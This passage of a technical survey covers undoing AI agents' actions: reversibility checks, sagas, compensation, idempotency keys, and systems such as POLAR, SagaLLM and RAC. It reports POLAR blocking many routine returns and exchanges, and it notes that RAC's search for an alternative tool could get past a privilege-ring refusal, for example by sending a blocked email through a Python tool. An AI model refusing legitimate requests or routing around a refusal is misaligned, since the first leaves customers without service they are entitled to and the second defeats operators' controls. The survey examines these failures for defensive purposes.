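Finally, the undo has to work when someone calls it. By then, the hotel may have moved its cancellation function, or the runtime may have demoted the agent to a ring where it can't cancel anything. Weber and colleagues' undo planner prepares for some failures by including backup steps, which run if an operation fails but the earlier state can still be reached. They describe a positive result from their check as a formal guarantee that an administrator can undo any sequence of the approved operations, but it holds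 only within their description of the cloud. When they checked all 35 operations, they removed unrecoverable errors from that description.

A developer can test some of these assumptions by running the whole path on a copy of the system, as GoEx proposed for databases. Developers can't use such a test to determine whether the real hotel will honor a cancellation next week.

### POLAR on customer-service tasks

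Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Waghmare and Sufi also used. They gave six models tasks in three domains and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model, domain and safety method, made up of 50 tasks tried three times. The score, called the reward, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the agents completed their tasks. The table shows how it changed when POLAR was added:

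| Model | Airline score without POLAR | Change on airline | Change on retail | Change on telecom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 0.277 | +0.110 | −0.033 | −0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 | +0.182 | +0.029 | +0.053 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.351 | +0.111 | −0.100 | +0.038 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 | +0.109 | −0.026 | 0.000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.527 | −0.073 | −0.242 | +0.020 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.660 | −0.119 | −0.209 | −0.060 |

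On airline tasks, the reward rose by between 0.11 and 0.18 for the four weaker models and fell for the two stronger ones. Across all three domains, it improved in only eight of 18 cases. The largest fall was on retail tasks, where gpt-oss-120B scored 0.455 without the check and 0.213 with it.

Some of these figures rest on few completed runs, because Kang and colleagues left out runs that ended in technical errors. When they compared only matching runs that had finished both with and without POLAR, Gemini's airline gain shrank to 0.067, and its 95% confidence interval included zero. The other three airline gains remained. All six models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. Six models are too few to show where the benefit stops, but the pattern gives no reason to expect a gain for a strong agent.

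The gains don't show that searching for an undo path was useful, either. In a further test with Qwen3-8B on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues made POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline table contains none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full table in the same series of tests. This is probably because a weak agent often changes the wrong booking. Refusing nearly every change prevents those mistakes, and it does no harm on tasks where the booking should be left alone.

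A higher reward also does not mean that POLAR prevented harm. If a customer asks to return a pair of shoes and POLAR refuses the return as irreversible, the reward falls, although the return would have harmed nobody. If the agent is about to send the customer's address to a stranger while correctly processing an exchange, stopping the disclosure would prevent serious harm, but a score based on the exchange might not change. To measure prevented harm, someone would have to decide whether each refused call was harmful and whether the customer had authorized it. Kang and colleagues have no such judgments for the 1,745 decisions that POLAR blocked.

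Many of the blocked calls were probably legitimate, judging by the tools involved. With gpt-oss-120B on retail tasks, POLAR blocked the tool for returning delivered items 150 times and the one for exchanging them 103 times. Both are routine customer requests. Irreversible actions call for care, but customers who ask for a return want its effects to be permanent.

On airline tasks, POLAR most often blocked the tools for changing flights and canceling reservations. Blocking cancellations is especially awkward because canceling is often how an agent undoes a booking. If the trip agent has booked the wrong week, the user needs it to cancel, but POLAR may block the cancellation because booking again would create a new reservation with a new number rather than restore the old one. A runtime that uses such a check should exempt calls that undo the agent's own recent actions.

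Asking the user to confirm an action would often be better than refusing it. POLAR has a setting that does this, but Kang and colleagues withheld its results because their records conflicted. The default test for consent is also crude. It searches the user's last three messages for words such as "yes", "okay" and "please", so a customer who only wrote "please check my order" would count as having agreed to an irreversible change. A safer version would show the user the exact call, ask for approval, and accept only a reply to that question.

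### The reversibility ratio of a whole task

POLAR judges the calls that an agent is about to make. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, propose a number for a whole task, which a developer can calculate before the agent starts. They study what happens when users change their minds while an agent is working, and they divide actions into four classes: those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that a further action can offset, and irreversible ones. The reversibility ratio is

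ρ = (tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse) / (all tools available for the task).

The trip agent has five tools. The flight search changes nothing, and the flight hold and car reservation have exact inverses while free cancellation lasts. The hotel booking can only be offset. Zhai and colleagues put email in the same class because the agent can send a correction, whereas POLAR scores it as irreversible. Under either classification, three of the five tools change nothing or have exact inverses, so the ratio is 0.6.

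If the user's new request conflicts with something the agent has already done, how hard it is to adapt depends on the class of that action. An action with an exact inverse is usually easy to undo. Offsetting an action without an inverse involves a loss that no better model or plan can avoid, and after an irreversible action the agent can't fully meet the new request. Zhai and colleagues conclude that a task of n steps will include on average at least (1 − ρ) × n actions with such unavoidable losses. For a ten-step trip with a ratio of 0.6, that means an average of at least four actions.

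The formula works only if the agent uses its tools about equally often, which agents rarely do. A trip with eight flight searches, one hotel booking and one email has two such actions, but the formula gives four. The ratio can also understate the danger. Giving the trip agent ten more search tools would raise the ratio from 0.6 to 0.87 without making the email any easier to recall.

Zhai and colleagues tested the prediction with simulated tools and the model DeepSeek-V3. The agent planned an event, arranged travel or published a report, and the user changed the request just after the agent's first action without an exact inverse. A separate copy of DeepSeek-V3 rated the results from 1 to 5. One group of agents undid their work back to the earliest conflicting step, a second group undid everything and started again, and a third had the revised request from the beginning:

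| Reversibility ratio | Quality after partial undo | Quality after full restart | Steps discarded by full restart | Quality with the revised request from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.70 | 3.93 | 4.0 | 3.89 |
| 0.75 | 3.06 | 3.07 | 10.1 | 3.83 |
| 0.50 | 2.84 | 2.80 | 15.1 | 3.52 |
| 0.25 | 2.92 | 2.67 | 12.1 | 3.36 |

Agents did best when every action was harmless or exactly reversible (a ratio of 1.00), as the theory predicts. Below that, the ratio predicted quality poorly. Quality after a partial undo fell sharply between 1.00 and 0.75 but changed little at lower ratios. Tasks with low ratios were also harder for agents that had the right request all along, so undoing doesn't explain all of the decline. The gap between those agents and the ones that made a partial undo was widest at a ratio of 0.75, where it was 0.77 points, and narrowed to 0.44 points at a ratio of 0.25.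 (Zhai and colleagues' text gives 0.87 for the last gap, which doesn't match their scores.) Partial undo saved a lot of work, since it discarded at most one step on average.

The ratio also doesn't depend on the order of the steps, which a developer can often change. In a separate simulation with a scripted stand-in for the model, a change of mind led to no discarded work if it came before the first action without an exact inverse. After that point, the later it came, the more work was discarded. The trip agent has the same five tools whether it emails the client first or last, so its ratio is 0.6 in both cases. But if it sends the email only after the user has checked the bookings, the user can still correct the week and pay only the hotel's cancellation fee.

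## How a saga undoes a multi-step task

If the trip agent books a flight and a hotel and then finds that the rental company has no cars, the runtime has to work out which earlier bookings to cancel, in what order, and what to do if a cancellation fails.

A single database can avoid leaving a task half-finished by grouping its changes into a transaction. If any change fails, the database discards them all, a property called atomicity. Other users can't see the changes until the transaction commits, which is called isolation. Databases often provide isolation by locking the records involved, so anyone else who needs those records has to wait. The wait isn't a problem when a payment takes a few milliseconds, but *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses tasks that hold a database's resources for much longer and delay shorter, more common tasks.

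The trip is also difficult because the airline, hotel and rental company each have their own database. In principle, they could share one transaction through a method called two-phase commit. A coordinator tells every database to prepare its change and hold it ready, then tells them all to commit if every one has done so. But each company would have to let an outsider's agent lock a seat, a room or a car while a language model decided what to do next. Temporal's *Saga Pattern*, a guide from a company that makes software for long-running tasks, adds that two-phase commit scales poorly and ties the participating systems closely together.

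### The two permitted outcomes

Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting a long task into a sequence of short transactions. Each one commits as soon as it finishes, and other users' transactions can run in between. They called such a task a saga. Every step T has a compensating transaction C, and a saga of n steps may end in only two ways:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (where j is less than n)

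Either every step succeeds, or the saga stops after j steps and the system compensates for those steps, starting with the latest.

A saga gives up isolation, so other people can see each step's effects before the saga has finished. Suppose the agent's hotel booking appears in the company's shared calendar, and a colleague books a room in the same hotel to join the meeting. If the saga then fails, it cancels the agent's room but not the colleague's, which was never part of the saga. Atomicity is also weaker. *Saga Pattern*, an entry in arc42's reference work on software quality, notes that audit records and intermediate states that others have already seen remain after a saga has compensated for its steps.

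In the 1987 design, a database management system guaranteed that the compensating transactions would run. An agent's runtime can't guarantee this, because it can only ask the hotel to cancel. Systems that adapt sagas to agents, such as SagaLLM and the one in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026), differ in how they find the compensating steps.

### Microsoft's saga orchestrator

Microsoft's toolkit runs sagas through an orchestrator, which Microsoft describes elsewhere as a central controller that tells each participant which operation to perform. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 11 — Saga Orchestration*, the developer gives each step an address for running it and, where possible, another for undoing it, along with a time limit and a number of retries. The orchestrator then tracks the step's state:

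| Step state | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Pending | The step hasn't started |
| Executing | The step is running |
| Committed | The step reported success |
| Failed | Every attempt ended in an error or ran out of time |
| Compensating | The undo is running |
| Compensated | The undo reported success |
| Compensation failed | The undo failed, or the step has none |

The process works as follows:

1. The orchestrator runs a step and waits up to 300 seconds by default.
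2. If the attempt fails and the step has retries left, the orchestrator waits a second and tries again.
3. If the last attempt fails, it marks the step as failed and returns the error to the developer's program.
4. When compensation starts, it goes through the committed steps from latest to earliest and calls each undo.
5. If every undo succeeds, it marks the saga as completed. If any undo fails, it marks the saga as escalated and lists the steps that it couldn't undo.

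An escalated saga leaves the outside systems inconsistent, and a person has to fix them. Microsoft tells developers to set up an alert for this.

A saga's "completed" status can mean either that every step succeeded or that the orchestrator undid them all. A manager who counted completed sagas without checking the individual steps would therefore count canceled trips as successes.

The orchestrator also treats any committed step without an undo address as a failed compensation. This makes sense for an email, but a flight search also lacks an undo address because it changes nothing. If a developer includes the search as a step and a later step fails, the saga ends as escalated even if the orchestrator has canceled every booking. The developer can avoid this by leaving searches out or giving them an undo that does nothing. Temporal is less strict about missing compensations. In its example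 of opening a customer account, the step that creates the account has no compensation because leaving an empty account behind is acceptable.

Microsoft requires the orchestrator to compensate after a step runs out of retries, but in the tutorial the developer's program has to request compensation. The tutorial's opening example requests it whether or not a step has failed. This does no harm there because the last step always fails, but a developer who copied the code with a working last step would see the whole task undone. The specification's checklist of 14 requirements for a conforming version doesn't mention sagas.

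Independent steps can run in parallel. The developer chooses whether all of them, more than half or at least one must succeed. If too few succeed, the orchestrator lists the successful steps that need undoing. The "at least one" rule suits copying a file to several servers better than booking rooms. An agent that tried three hotels at once could satisfy the rule with three bookings, and the developer's program would have to cancel two.

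The toolkit can also save checkpoints, which record that a step has achieved its goal, so that a restarted saga can skip it. In the public preview, the toolkit stores them but doesn't use them, so its plan for a restart includes every step. If the trip agent crashed after booking the hotel, a restart that followed this plan would book the hotel again.

### No cars in the city

Suppose the agent holds the flight, books the hotel and then finds that the rental company has no cars. The orchestrator cancels the hotel, then releases the flight:

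| Step | When the car booking fails | After compensation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the flight | Committed | Compensated | $0 |
| Book the hotel | Committed | Compensated | $40 |
| Reserve the car | Failed | Failed | $0 |
| Email the client | Pending | Pending | $0 |

The saga is marked as completed, though the user has no trip and has lost $40. The fee doesn't appear in any of the states, because the hotel's cancellation function worked as the developer expected. If the agent had reserved the car before the hotel, the same shortage would have cost the user nothing. Steps that are likely to fail should generally come before steps that are expensive to undo.

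Compensation runs in reverse order because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose the agent creates a temporary payment card and then uses it to book the hotel. If the orchestrator closed the card before canceling the room, the hotel might have nowhere to send the refund.

Undoing steps in reverse order can still cause problems when a compensation fails. Temporal and Microsoft both continue with the remaining compensations, which is sensible if the steps are independent. But if the hotel's cancellation fails, continuing would close the card while the booking still depends on it. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a stricter rule. It doesn't compensate for a step while the effect of a dependent step still exists or may yet occur, so it would keep the card open until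 the hotel had canceled the room.

### Bookings that time out

A failed step may still have changed something. Suppose the hotel makes the booking, but its reply gets lost and the call times out. The orchestrator marks the step as failed and never cancels the room, because it compensates only for committed steps. If the step has a retry left, the agent may book a second room, and the saga will record only the second booking.

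Temporal recommends registering a step's compensation before the step runs, so that the compensation runs even if the step fails partway through. In its example, a service charges a credit card just before reporting an error. But registering the compensation early means the runtime will sometimes try to undo something that never happened. It may also run the same undo twice if the reply to the first attempt gets lost.

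Compensating actions therefore need to be idempotent, or safe to repeat, and to do nothing if there is nothing to undo. "Cancel booking 812" can meet both conditions. "Pay the customer $160" meets neither, because it pays $320 if it runs twice and pays even when there is nothing to refund. A developer can often make such an action safe to repeat by sending an idempotency key, a unique identifier, with the request. The service ignores the request if it has already handled one with that key. The same method can prevent a retry from booking a second room.

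This works only if the hotel supports such keys and a retry carries the original one. Ding and colleagues warn that an agent restored from a checkpoint tends to write slightly different requests, which outside services treat as new. The runtime, rather than the model, should therefore create and store the keys.

If the hotel doesn't support keys, the runtime can check whether the booking exists before trying again. If it does, no retry is needed. If no booking is found, the original request could still be in a queue and produce one ten seconds later. Zhu and colleagues therefore consider a retry safe only if the service also guarantees that no earlier request can still take effect.

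Researchers tested a planner that recommends what to do after an unclear result, such as checking again, waiting, retrying, compensating or handing the task to a person. In simulated tasks, two language models verifiably completed 30 of 58 cases with the planner's advice, compared with 9 of 58 when they had only the evidence. But the planner was given every way the simulated services might behave, which a real runtime wouldn't have. In a separate test without language models, three simpler methods each completed as many cases as the planner (28 of 37). Models seem to benefit from clear advice, but simple rules might be enough to provide that advice.

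### Why the email goes last

arc42 divides a saga's steps into three kinds. Compensatable steps have a compensating action. The pivot is the step after which the saga can only go forward. Retriable steps come after the pivot, and the developer designs them so that repeated attempts eventually succeed.

In the trip example, the email is the pivot and the last step. If the agent sent it before trying to reserve a car and no car was available, the client would have a confirmation for a trip that the orchestrator had just canceled. The orchestrator would also mark the email as a failed compensation and escalate the saga. Microsoft advises developers to put emails and notifications last for this reason. The saga in mosiddi's post has its steps in the wrong order, because it sends an email before updating a customer database.

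Only one step can be last, so if a task has two irreversible steps, the one that might fail permanently should run before the other. Suppose the agent also has to buy a non-refundable train ticket. It should buy the ticket before sending the email, because the train may sell out, whereas the runtime can usually keep retrying the email until it goes through.

Sending the email last protects the client from a later failure, but the email itself could still be wrong. Tallam's Five-Plane architecture addresses this with a policy that classifies each action in advance as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit authorization for non-compensable actions. Tallam acknowledges that whoever writes the policy still has the hard task of deciding which irreversible actions are worth allowing.

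Some compensations need a person's decision too. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) argues that when no compensating action can return a user's deposit, the system should let the user decide what to do instead of rolling back. Likewise, before spending $40 to cancel the hotel room, the runtime could ask whether the user would rather keep the trip and take taxis.

### The chance of a full undo

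Suppose that each compensating action works 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten steps of a saga are successfully undone is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82.

About 18% of the ten-step sagas that needed a full undo would therefore end as escalated. For the trip's two bookings, the figure would be about 4%.

If the runtime retried each failed compensation once, with the same independent chance of success, each step would have a 99.96% chance of being undone and the whole saga about 99.6%. In practice, the failures often have a common cause. If the hotel's system is down, it will probably still be down a second later. If the runtime has demoted the agent to Ring 3, the agent can't carry out any of its compensations. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* proposes putting the compensating action in the same capability token that permits the original action, which might prevent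 this problem, though the paper calls the idea "highly contestable".

Microsoft's tutorial describes retries for ordinary steps but not for compensations, so a developer who wants compensations to retry should build that into the undo function. Temporal recommends retrying compensations until they succeed. Retrying works for a brief outage, but not when a cancellation deadline has passed.

### Fifteen minutes to fail

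By default, Microsoft's specification allows two retries and 300 seconds for each attempt. The retries are in addition to the first attempt, so a step that keeps timing out takes

3 × 300 + 2 × 1 = 902 seconds,

or about 15 minutes. (The specification lengthens the delay after each retry, which adds about a second.) In the tutorial, however, a step has no retries unless the developer asks for them, so the same step would fail after five minutes. Developers should set the number themselves.

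If the rental company's system stops responding, the orchestrator may therefore wait 15 minutes before it starts canceling the hotel. A hotel that allowed free cancellation for only ten minutes after booking would then charge the user. The orchestrator can't account for this deadline, because a saga step has no field for the undo window.

The orchestrator undoes the first booking last, so that booking needs the longest undo window. The window has to outlast all the later steps, their retries and their compensations. At the maximum settings that Microsoft's checks accept, ten retries and a 24-hour limit on each attempt, a single step could take 11 days to fail. A developer who set the car booking's limit to 30 seconds and kept two retries would learn of the failure within 92 seconds. But a shorter limit also produces more timeouts in which the booking may have gone through.

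### When every step reports success

In the original example, the agent picks the wrong week, but the airline still holds the seat, the hotel and the rental company accept their bookings, and the email reaches the client. Every step commits, so the saga never starts to compensate. Railway's system likewise carried out the request that deleted PocketOS's database. The main gap in sagas as a safety control is that they react only when a step reports failure, so they miss the many harmful actions that complete successfully.

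Agents can't be relied on to fill this gap. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested whether agents noticed faults in their tools. They noticed about 91% of obvious faults, such as a timeout or a missing tool, but only 58.8% of cases where a tool returned a plausible but wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had succeeded.

Those false alarms would matter a great deal if an agent could start a saga's compensation whenever it suspected a tool result was wrong, because each one might cancel a trip that had no problems. Suppose that one tool result in 100 is wrong and the same rates apply. Of 10,000 results, the agent would correctly flag about 59 and wrongly flag about 2,650, so 98% of its alarms would be false.

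Automatic checks can be more selective. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes SilentGuard, which looks for replies that report success but don't answer the request. For example, a hotel search might return nonrefundable rooms when the agent asked for only refundable ones. SilentGuard withholds values that fail its most reliable checks and points the agent to another tool that could redo the step. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* (2026) only adds a warning to the suspicious result. These warnings helped models from three providers complete more tasks, but had no measurable net effect on a separate set. When the tools were working properly, the warnings rescued some runs and harmed others.

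Neither system undoes anything, although a developer could use such a check to pause a saga and ask a person whether to compensate. Neither would catch the wrong week, because the hotel booked the dates the agent requested. A check would catch that mistake only if it compared the booking with the user's request.

A refusal by the runtime can also start compensation. In Microsoft's tutorial, if an agent's ring doesn't permit the next step, the program undoes the whole saga. This would be a poor choice for the trip, because the agent in Ring 2 would make all three bookings, fail to get permission for the email and then cancel everything, at a cost of $40. If the program hasn't checked the required rings in advance, it should pause at the email and ask for approval.

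Stopping an agent can have the same effect. Under Microsoft's specification, if the kill switch can't hand the agent's unfinished steps to a substitute, it marks them for compensation. Tallam's design can also roll back when a tool's response shows an unintended effect. Its policies can permit an action only while a condition holds, which implicitly authorizes compensation if the condition stops being true. For example, a policy might permit the trip only while the client's meeting is in the calendar.

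The user is the most reliable judge of whether the bookings are for the wrong week, but can easily notice the mistake too late for the toolkit's orchestrator to undo it. "Completed" is a final state, so a saga can't move from it to "compensating". If the user reads the bookings an hour after the saga has finished, someone has to cancel them by other means.

A developer can avoid this by making the user's approval a step just before the email. If the user rejects the bookings, the step fails and the developer's program starts the compensation. The step needs a longer time limit than the default 300 seconds because the user may be away. The bookings' undo windows keep running during the wait. Staging avoids this problem by holding the effects back.

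### Agents that change the same records

Compensation is harder when several agents work at once. Suppose a company's travel budget is $1,000. The trip agent books the $200 hotel and sets the budget to $800, then another agent spends $300 and sets it to $500. If the trip fails and its saga restores the original $1,000, the balance no longer reflects the other agent's spending. Adding the $160 refund to the current balance gives the correct figure of $660. But unlike restoring a fixed figure, adding a refund isn't safe to repeat, so it needs an idempotency key.

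Agents are especially prone to such conflicts because they are slow to decide. *Position* (2026), a paper on coordinating several agents, notes that a model may take seconds or minutes to choose an action that a tool completes in milliseconds. Another agent can change the same records while the model is deciding. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026), current orchestrators don't track what each agent reads and writes, so they can't detect these changes.

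Tallam relies on optimistic concurrency control, a database method that lets everyone work without locks and checks for conflicts before accepting changes. But the Five-Plane architecture doesn't specify how to recognize a conflict between agents, which Tallam lists as an open problem. Two changes to the same database record clearly conflict, but it is harder for a program to recognize that canceling a hotel booking conflicts with another agent's plan to hold a meeting there.

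*CoAgent* (2026) goes further for conflicts in shared files and systems, aiming for a result that the agents could have reached by working one at a time. Before each write, the runtime registers a way to undo it, such as reapplying the previous Kubernetes configuration. If two writes happen in the wrong order, the runtime can undo them and rerun them in the right order without consulting the model. This is practical for a configuration that the company controls, but reordering hotel bookings this way could cost another $40 per cancellation, and somebody else might take the room before the agent could rebook it.

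## Undo steps written by developers, planned by models or rebuilt from a log

A developer can write a saga only if the steps are known in advance, but agents often choose their steps as they go. In a common pattern called ReAct (short for "reason and act"), the model picks one action, reads the result and then picks the next. The trip agent might book the hotel before the flight, try two rental companies or add a train, depending on what it finds. Five tools and ten steps allow 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million, so nobody can write a recovery path for each.

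If each tool has an undo and there is a record of which steps ran, nobody has to write a recovery path. The path is the undo for each recorded step, usually in reverse order. A developer can write the undo into each tool, a model can plan it before the task starts, or the runtime can look it up after something fails.

### Writing the undo into each tool

Restate, which makes software for running long tasks reliably, gives an example of a travel-booking agent whose undo steps are written by developers. Each booking tool adds its own cancellation to a list just before it makes the booking. If a later tool reports an error that retrying can't fix, ordinary code runs the cancellations in reverse order. The model can call the tools in any order because the list is built as they run. Each cancellation uses an identifier that the program had before the booking began, so it doesn't depend on a reply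 from the hotel.

A developer can easily write five undo functions, but not hundreds for tools from other companies' MCP servers. The rollback also starts only after an error. If the model finds no suitable car and writes an apology, or reaches the example's limit of ten steps, the program returns normally and leaves the flight and hotel booked.

### SagaLLM plans the undo first

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, avoid the problem of unknown steps by having a model plan the whole task before any of it runs. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000:

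1. A model proposes itineraries and revises them until the user chooses one.
2. The system turns the chosen itinerary into a saga of five bookings: a flight, a Berlin hotel, a train, a Cologne hotel and a return flight. Each booking has a compensating action.
3. The system makes the bookings in order. If one fails, it compensates for the earlier ones and sends an error report back to the planning stage.
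4. The model revises the plan, and the user checks it before the bookings start again.

The system also keeps a dependency graph, a list of entries (oᵢ, oⱼ, cᵢⱼ). Each entry means that operation oⱼ depends on operation oᵢ under condition cᵢⱼ. For example, the Cologne hotel might depend on the train arriving the same day. If the train booking fails, the system can follow the graph to the Cologne hotel and replan that part of the trip without changing the stay in Berlin.

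Chang and Geng use separate validation agents because they don't trust a model to check its own plan, especially in a long conversation where it may lose track of earlier instructions. Each validation agent sees only a small part of the record. Some check a single agent's output, such as whether the hotel covers every night. Others check that different agents' outputs are consistent, such as whether the train leaves after the flight lands. A serious problem triggers compensation, so SagaLLM can start a rollback even when every tool has reported success. Microsoft's orchestrator can't do this, so a model's false alarm can't make it cancel a good trip.

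In March 2025, Chang and Geng tested four models on four scheduling problems from their own benchmark, REALM-Bench. In one problem, a family must fit airport pick-ups around a 6:00 Thanksgiving dinner, and then one flight lands three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised plan left the turkey in the oven with nobody at home, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and moved dinner to 6:30. In another problem, an accident at 1:00 triples travel times around the airport. DeepSeek R1 then planned for a driver to leave for the airport, although he had arrived there 20 minutes before the accident.

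SagaLLM is meant to prevent such errors by storing finished steps outside the model, where a new plan can't rewrite them. After the accident, it would calculate a journey's new length as

new time = time already driven + 3 × (normal time − time already driven).

A 40-minute drive already ten minutes under way would therefore take 10 + 3 × 30 = 100 minutes. OpenAI's o1 calculated the same figure without SagaLLM, and everyone in its plan arrived on time for the wedding photos. Chang and Geng nevertheless write that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, because o1's plan didn't account for whether the car had already passed the accident site.

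The SagaLLM paper describes how the system would fix the models' plans but gives no success rates. Its test problems involved only schedules, where compensating for a step means deleting an entry. The tests are evidence that models drop constraints when plans change, but they don't show that SagaLLM can reliably cancel a real hotel booking.

### RAC rebuilds the path from a log

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, published in May 2026 by researchers at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, lets the agent choose its steps freely and works out the recovery path only if something fails. It works as follows:

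1. An interceptor, a piece of code between the agent and its tools, writes each call to a persistent log before running it.
2. If the call succeeds, the interceptor adds the result to the log.
3. If the call fails and the error looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again. It judges this from error codes and by asking a model.
4. If that doesn't work, RAC asks a model for an alternative tool and runs it.
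5. If that fails too, RAC uses the log to rebuild a graph of the completed calls. It then compensates for all of them, undoing each step before the steps it depended on.
6. RAC adds a summary of what happened to the text the model sees, and the agent continues from there.

The last step lets the agent adapt without managing the recovery itself. Suppose one agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and a second agent is meant to charge a fee afterwards. If the hotel change fails, RAC restores the old flight and records this in the summary, so the second agent can see that it shouldn't charge the fee. Developers can add RAC to agents built with common frameworks such as LangGraph, usually without changing the agent's code.

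Steps 3 to 5 each carry a risk. A retry may duplicate a booking if the reply to the first request was lost. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by letting outside services complete a change and then dropping the reply, in 12 business workflows run by two small Llama models. Simple retries duplicated the change in 53% of trials (512 of 960). A log on the agent's side lowered this only to 52%, because it couldn't show what had happened at the outside service. Idempotency keys prevented every duplicate in the three workflows whose services supported them, but the overall rate was still 45% because many services had no protection.

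RAC wasn't part of that test, but its log has the same blind spot, and its published algorithm retries whenever the error looks temporary.

RAC's search for an alternative tool could bypass other controls. In its algorithm, a permanent error rules out only a retry. If a privilege-ring check refused the trip agent's email, RAC would therefore prompt a model for another way to do the same thing. The model might suggest sending the message with the Python tool, which the rings allow. A developer who combines the two systems should make RAC treat a refusal as final.

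RAC's published rollback procedure stops and reports an error as soon as one compensation fails. If the hotel's cancellation system is down, RAC would never release the flight hold, even though that step would have worked. Microsoft's orchestrator would still try to release the flight hold.

### Finding the undo and its inputs

To undo a flight booking, RAC has to know which tool cancels flights and which booking to cancel. It looks for the tool in three places, in this order:

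1. **The developer's settings.** When creating the agent, the developer can list pairs such as "book flight" and "cancel flight".
2. **The tool's MCP description.** Whoever made the tool can add an annotation, "x-compensation-tool", that names another tool on the same server. Every agent that uses the server can then find it.
3. **A model's guess.** If neither source has an answer, RAC asks a language model to choose from the available tools.

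(An earlier part of the paper puts the MCP description ahead of the developer's settings. The order matters only if they disagree.)

The cancellation tool then needs its inputs, such as the confirmation number from the airline's reply. A developer can specify where to find them. Otherwise, RAC gives a model the inputs and outputs of all the earlier calls and has it match them to the inputs the tool needs. With *react-agent-compensation*, a similar software library, a developer can state that the cancellation's "booking_id" comes from "result.booking_id", write a small function to extract it, or have the library look for common identifier names. The library uses a different name for its MCP annotation, "x-compensation-pair", so a server labeled for one system may not work with the other.

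Even a correctly paired undo can't run if the log lacks the information it needs. In one of the library's examples, the undo for deleting an item is to add it again. Adding an item requires a name, but the deletion call contains only the item's number, and the reply contains only confirmation that the deletion worked. The undo can't run unless the name appears elsewhere in the log. Even if the undo runs, the item may come back with a different number.

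The runtime therefore has to save some information before the action. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for databases with software that sits between the agent and the database. Before a command changes any rows, the software copies their original values within the same transaction. *NaSh* (2025) proposes that services also help by including in every reply an "undo context" with the information needed to reverse the call and the deadline for doing so. The hotel would then send its cancellation terms with the booking, so the runtime wouldn't have to guess them.

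A model that picks an undo by its name can also choose one that does too much. Waghmare and Sufi tried to undo the creation of a table in SQLite, a widely used database program, by dropping the table, which looks like the obvious reverse. This deleted any row that somebody else had added in the meantime, and it left behind an internal table that hadn't been there before. Zhu and colleagues therefore require someone to declare that an action is reversible, and don't accept a working delete function as proof.

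In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave 600 tasks to an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. For each task, the model had to change an agent's own software, such as its settings or tools, and write a program to undo the change. Of the 478 changes that worked as intended, 197 (41%) had an undo that failed when tested from a range of starting states. For 149 of those 197, an automatic search couldn't build a working undo from the basic operations available either. With a richer set of operations, the search solved 143 cases that it couldn't solve with the basic ones, and the model fixed 142 of them.

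The 41% doesn't apply to bookings, because editing an agent's settings is quite different from canceling a hotel. But all 197 changes looked successful until somebody ran the undo, and a runtime that gets an undo from a model only after a failure can't test it before it's needed.

### How RAC performed

RAC's developers compared it with SagaLLM and with two ordinary ReAct agents, one of which had instructions and examples for recovering from failures. They repeated each problem three times, usually with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and inexpensive model from 2025. Unless otherwise stated, RAC used a model's guesses to find its compensations.

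They tested a modified version of SagaLLM because the published code failed when they ran it and Chang and Geng didn't reply to their questions. They filled in a missing stage, rewrote prompts and repaired errors in the code that SagaLLM generated. They also limited it to three rounds of planning. They have released the modified version. Its poor results could partly reflect their repairs.

The first test used the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench with added failures:

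| Domain | ReAct | ReAct with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 82% | 82% | 97% | 97% |
| Retail | 90% | 91% | 98% | 100% |
| Telecom | 45% | Not reported | 100% | 99% |

These success rates include runs in which the agent declined the task and left nothing half-finished. In telecom, SagaLLM had a 100% success rate by this measure but completed only 2% of the tasks, while RAC completed 99%. This difference matters much more to a customer whose phone doesn't work than the one-point gap in the table. RAC used about 176,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per telecom task, compared with SagaLLM's 100,000, probably because it did more of the work.

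The second test used five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions listed everything that could go wrong. SagaLLM used between 1.7 and 26 times as many tokens as RAC and took far longer, up to 11 minutes for a task that RAC finished in 15 seconds. But the basic ReAct agent succeeded in all 15 runs using similar resources to RAC, so these problems provide no evidence that RAC's recovery was useful. The paper also reports RAC's score on one of the problems as three out of three in one table and one out of three in another.

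The most relevant test is the third, for which the developers wrote three problems with failures that the agent wasn't told about. In the first two, the agent schedules jobs on machines that break down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, it books unrelated flights for three people, and the third booking always fails, so it has to cancel the first two. Each cell shows the number of successful runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and then with GPT-5.4, a much stronger model:

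| Problem | ReAct | ReAct with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns (3 runs) | 0, then 0 | 3, then 3 | 1, then 1 | 3, then 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns (3 runs) | 0, then 3 | 0, then 3 | 2, then 0 | 3, then 3 |
| Group booking (3 runs) | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 1, then 0 | 2, then 0 |
| Total (9 runs) | 0, then 3 | 3, then 6 | 4, then 1 | 8, then 6 |

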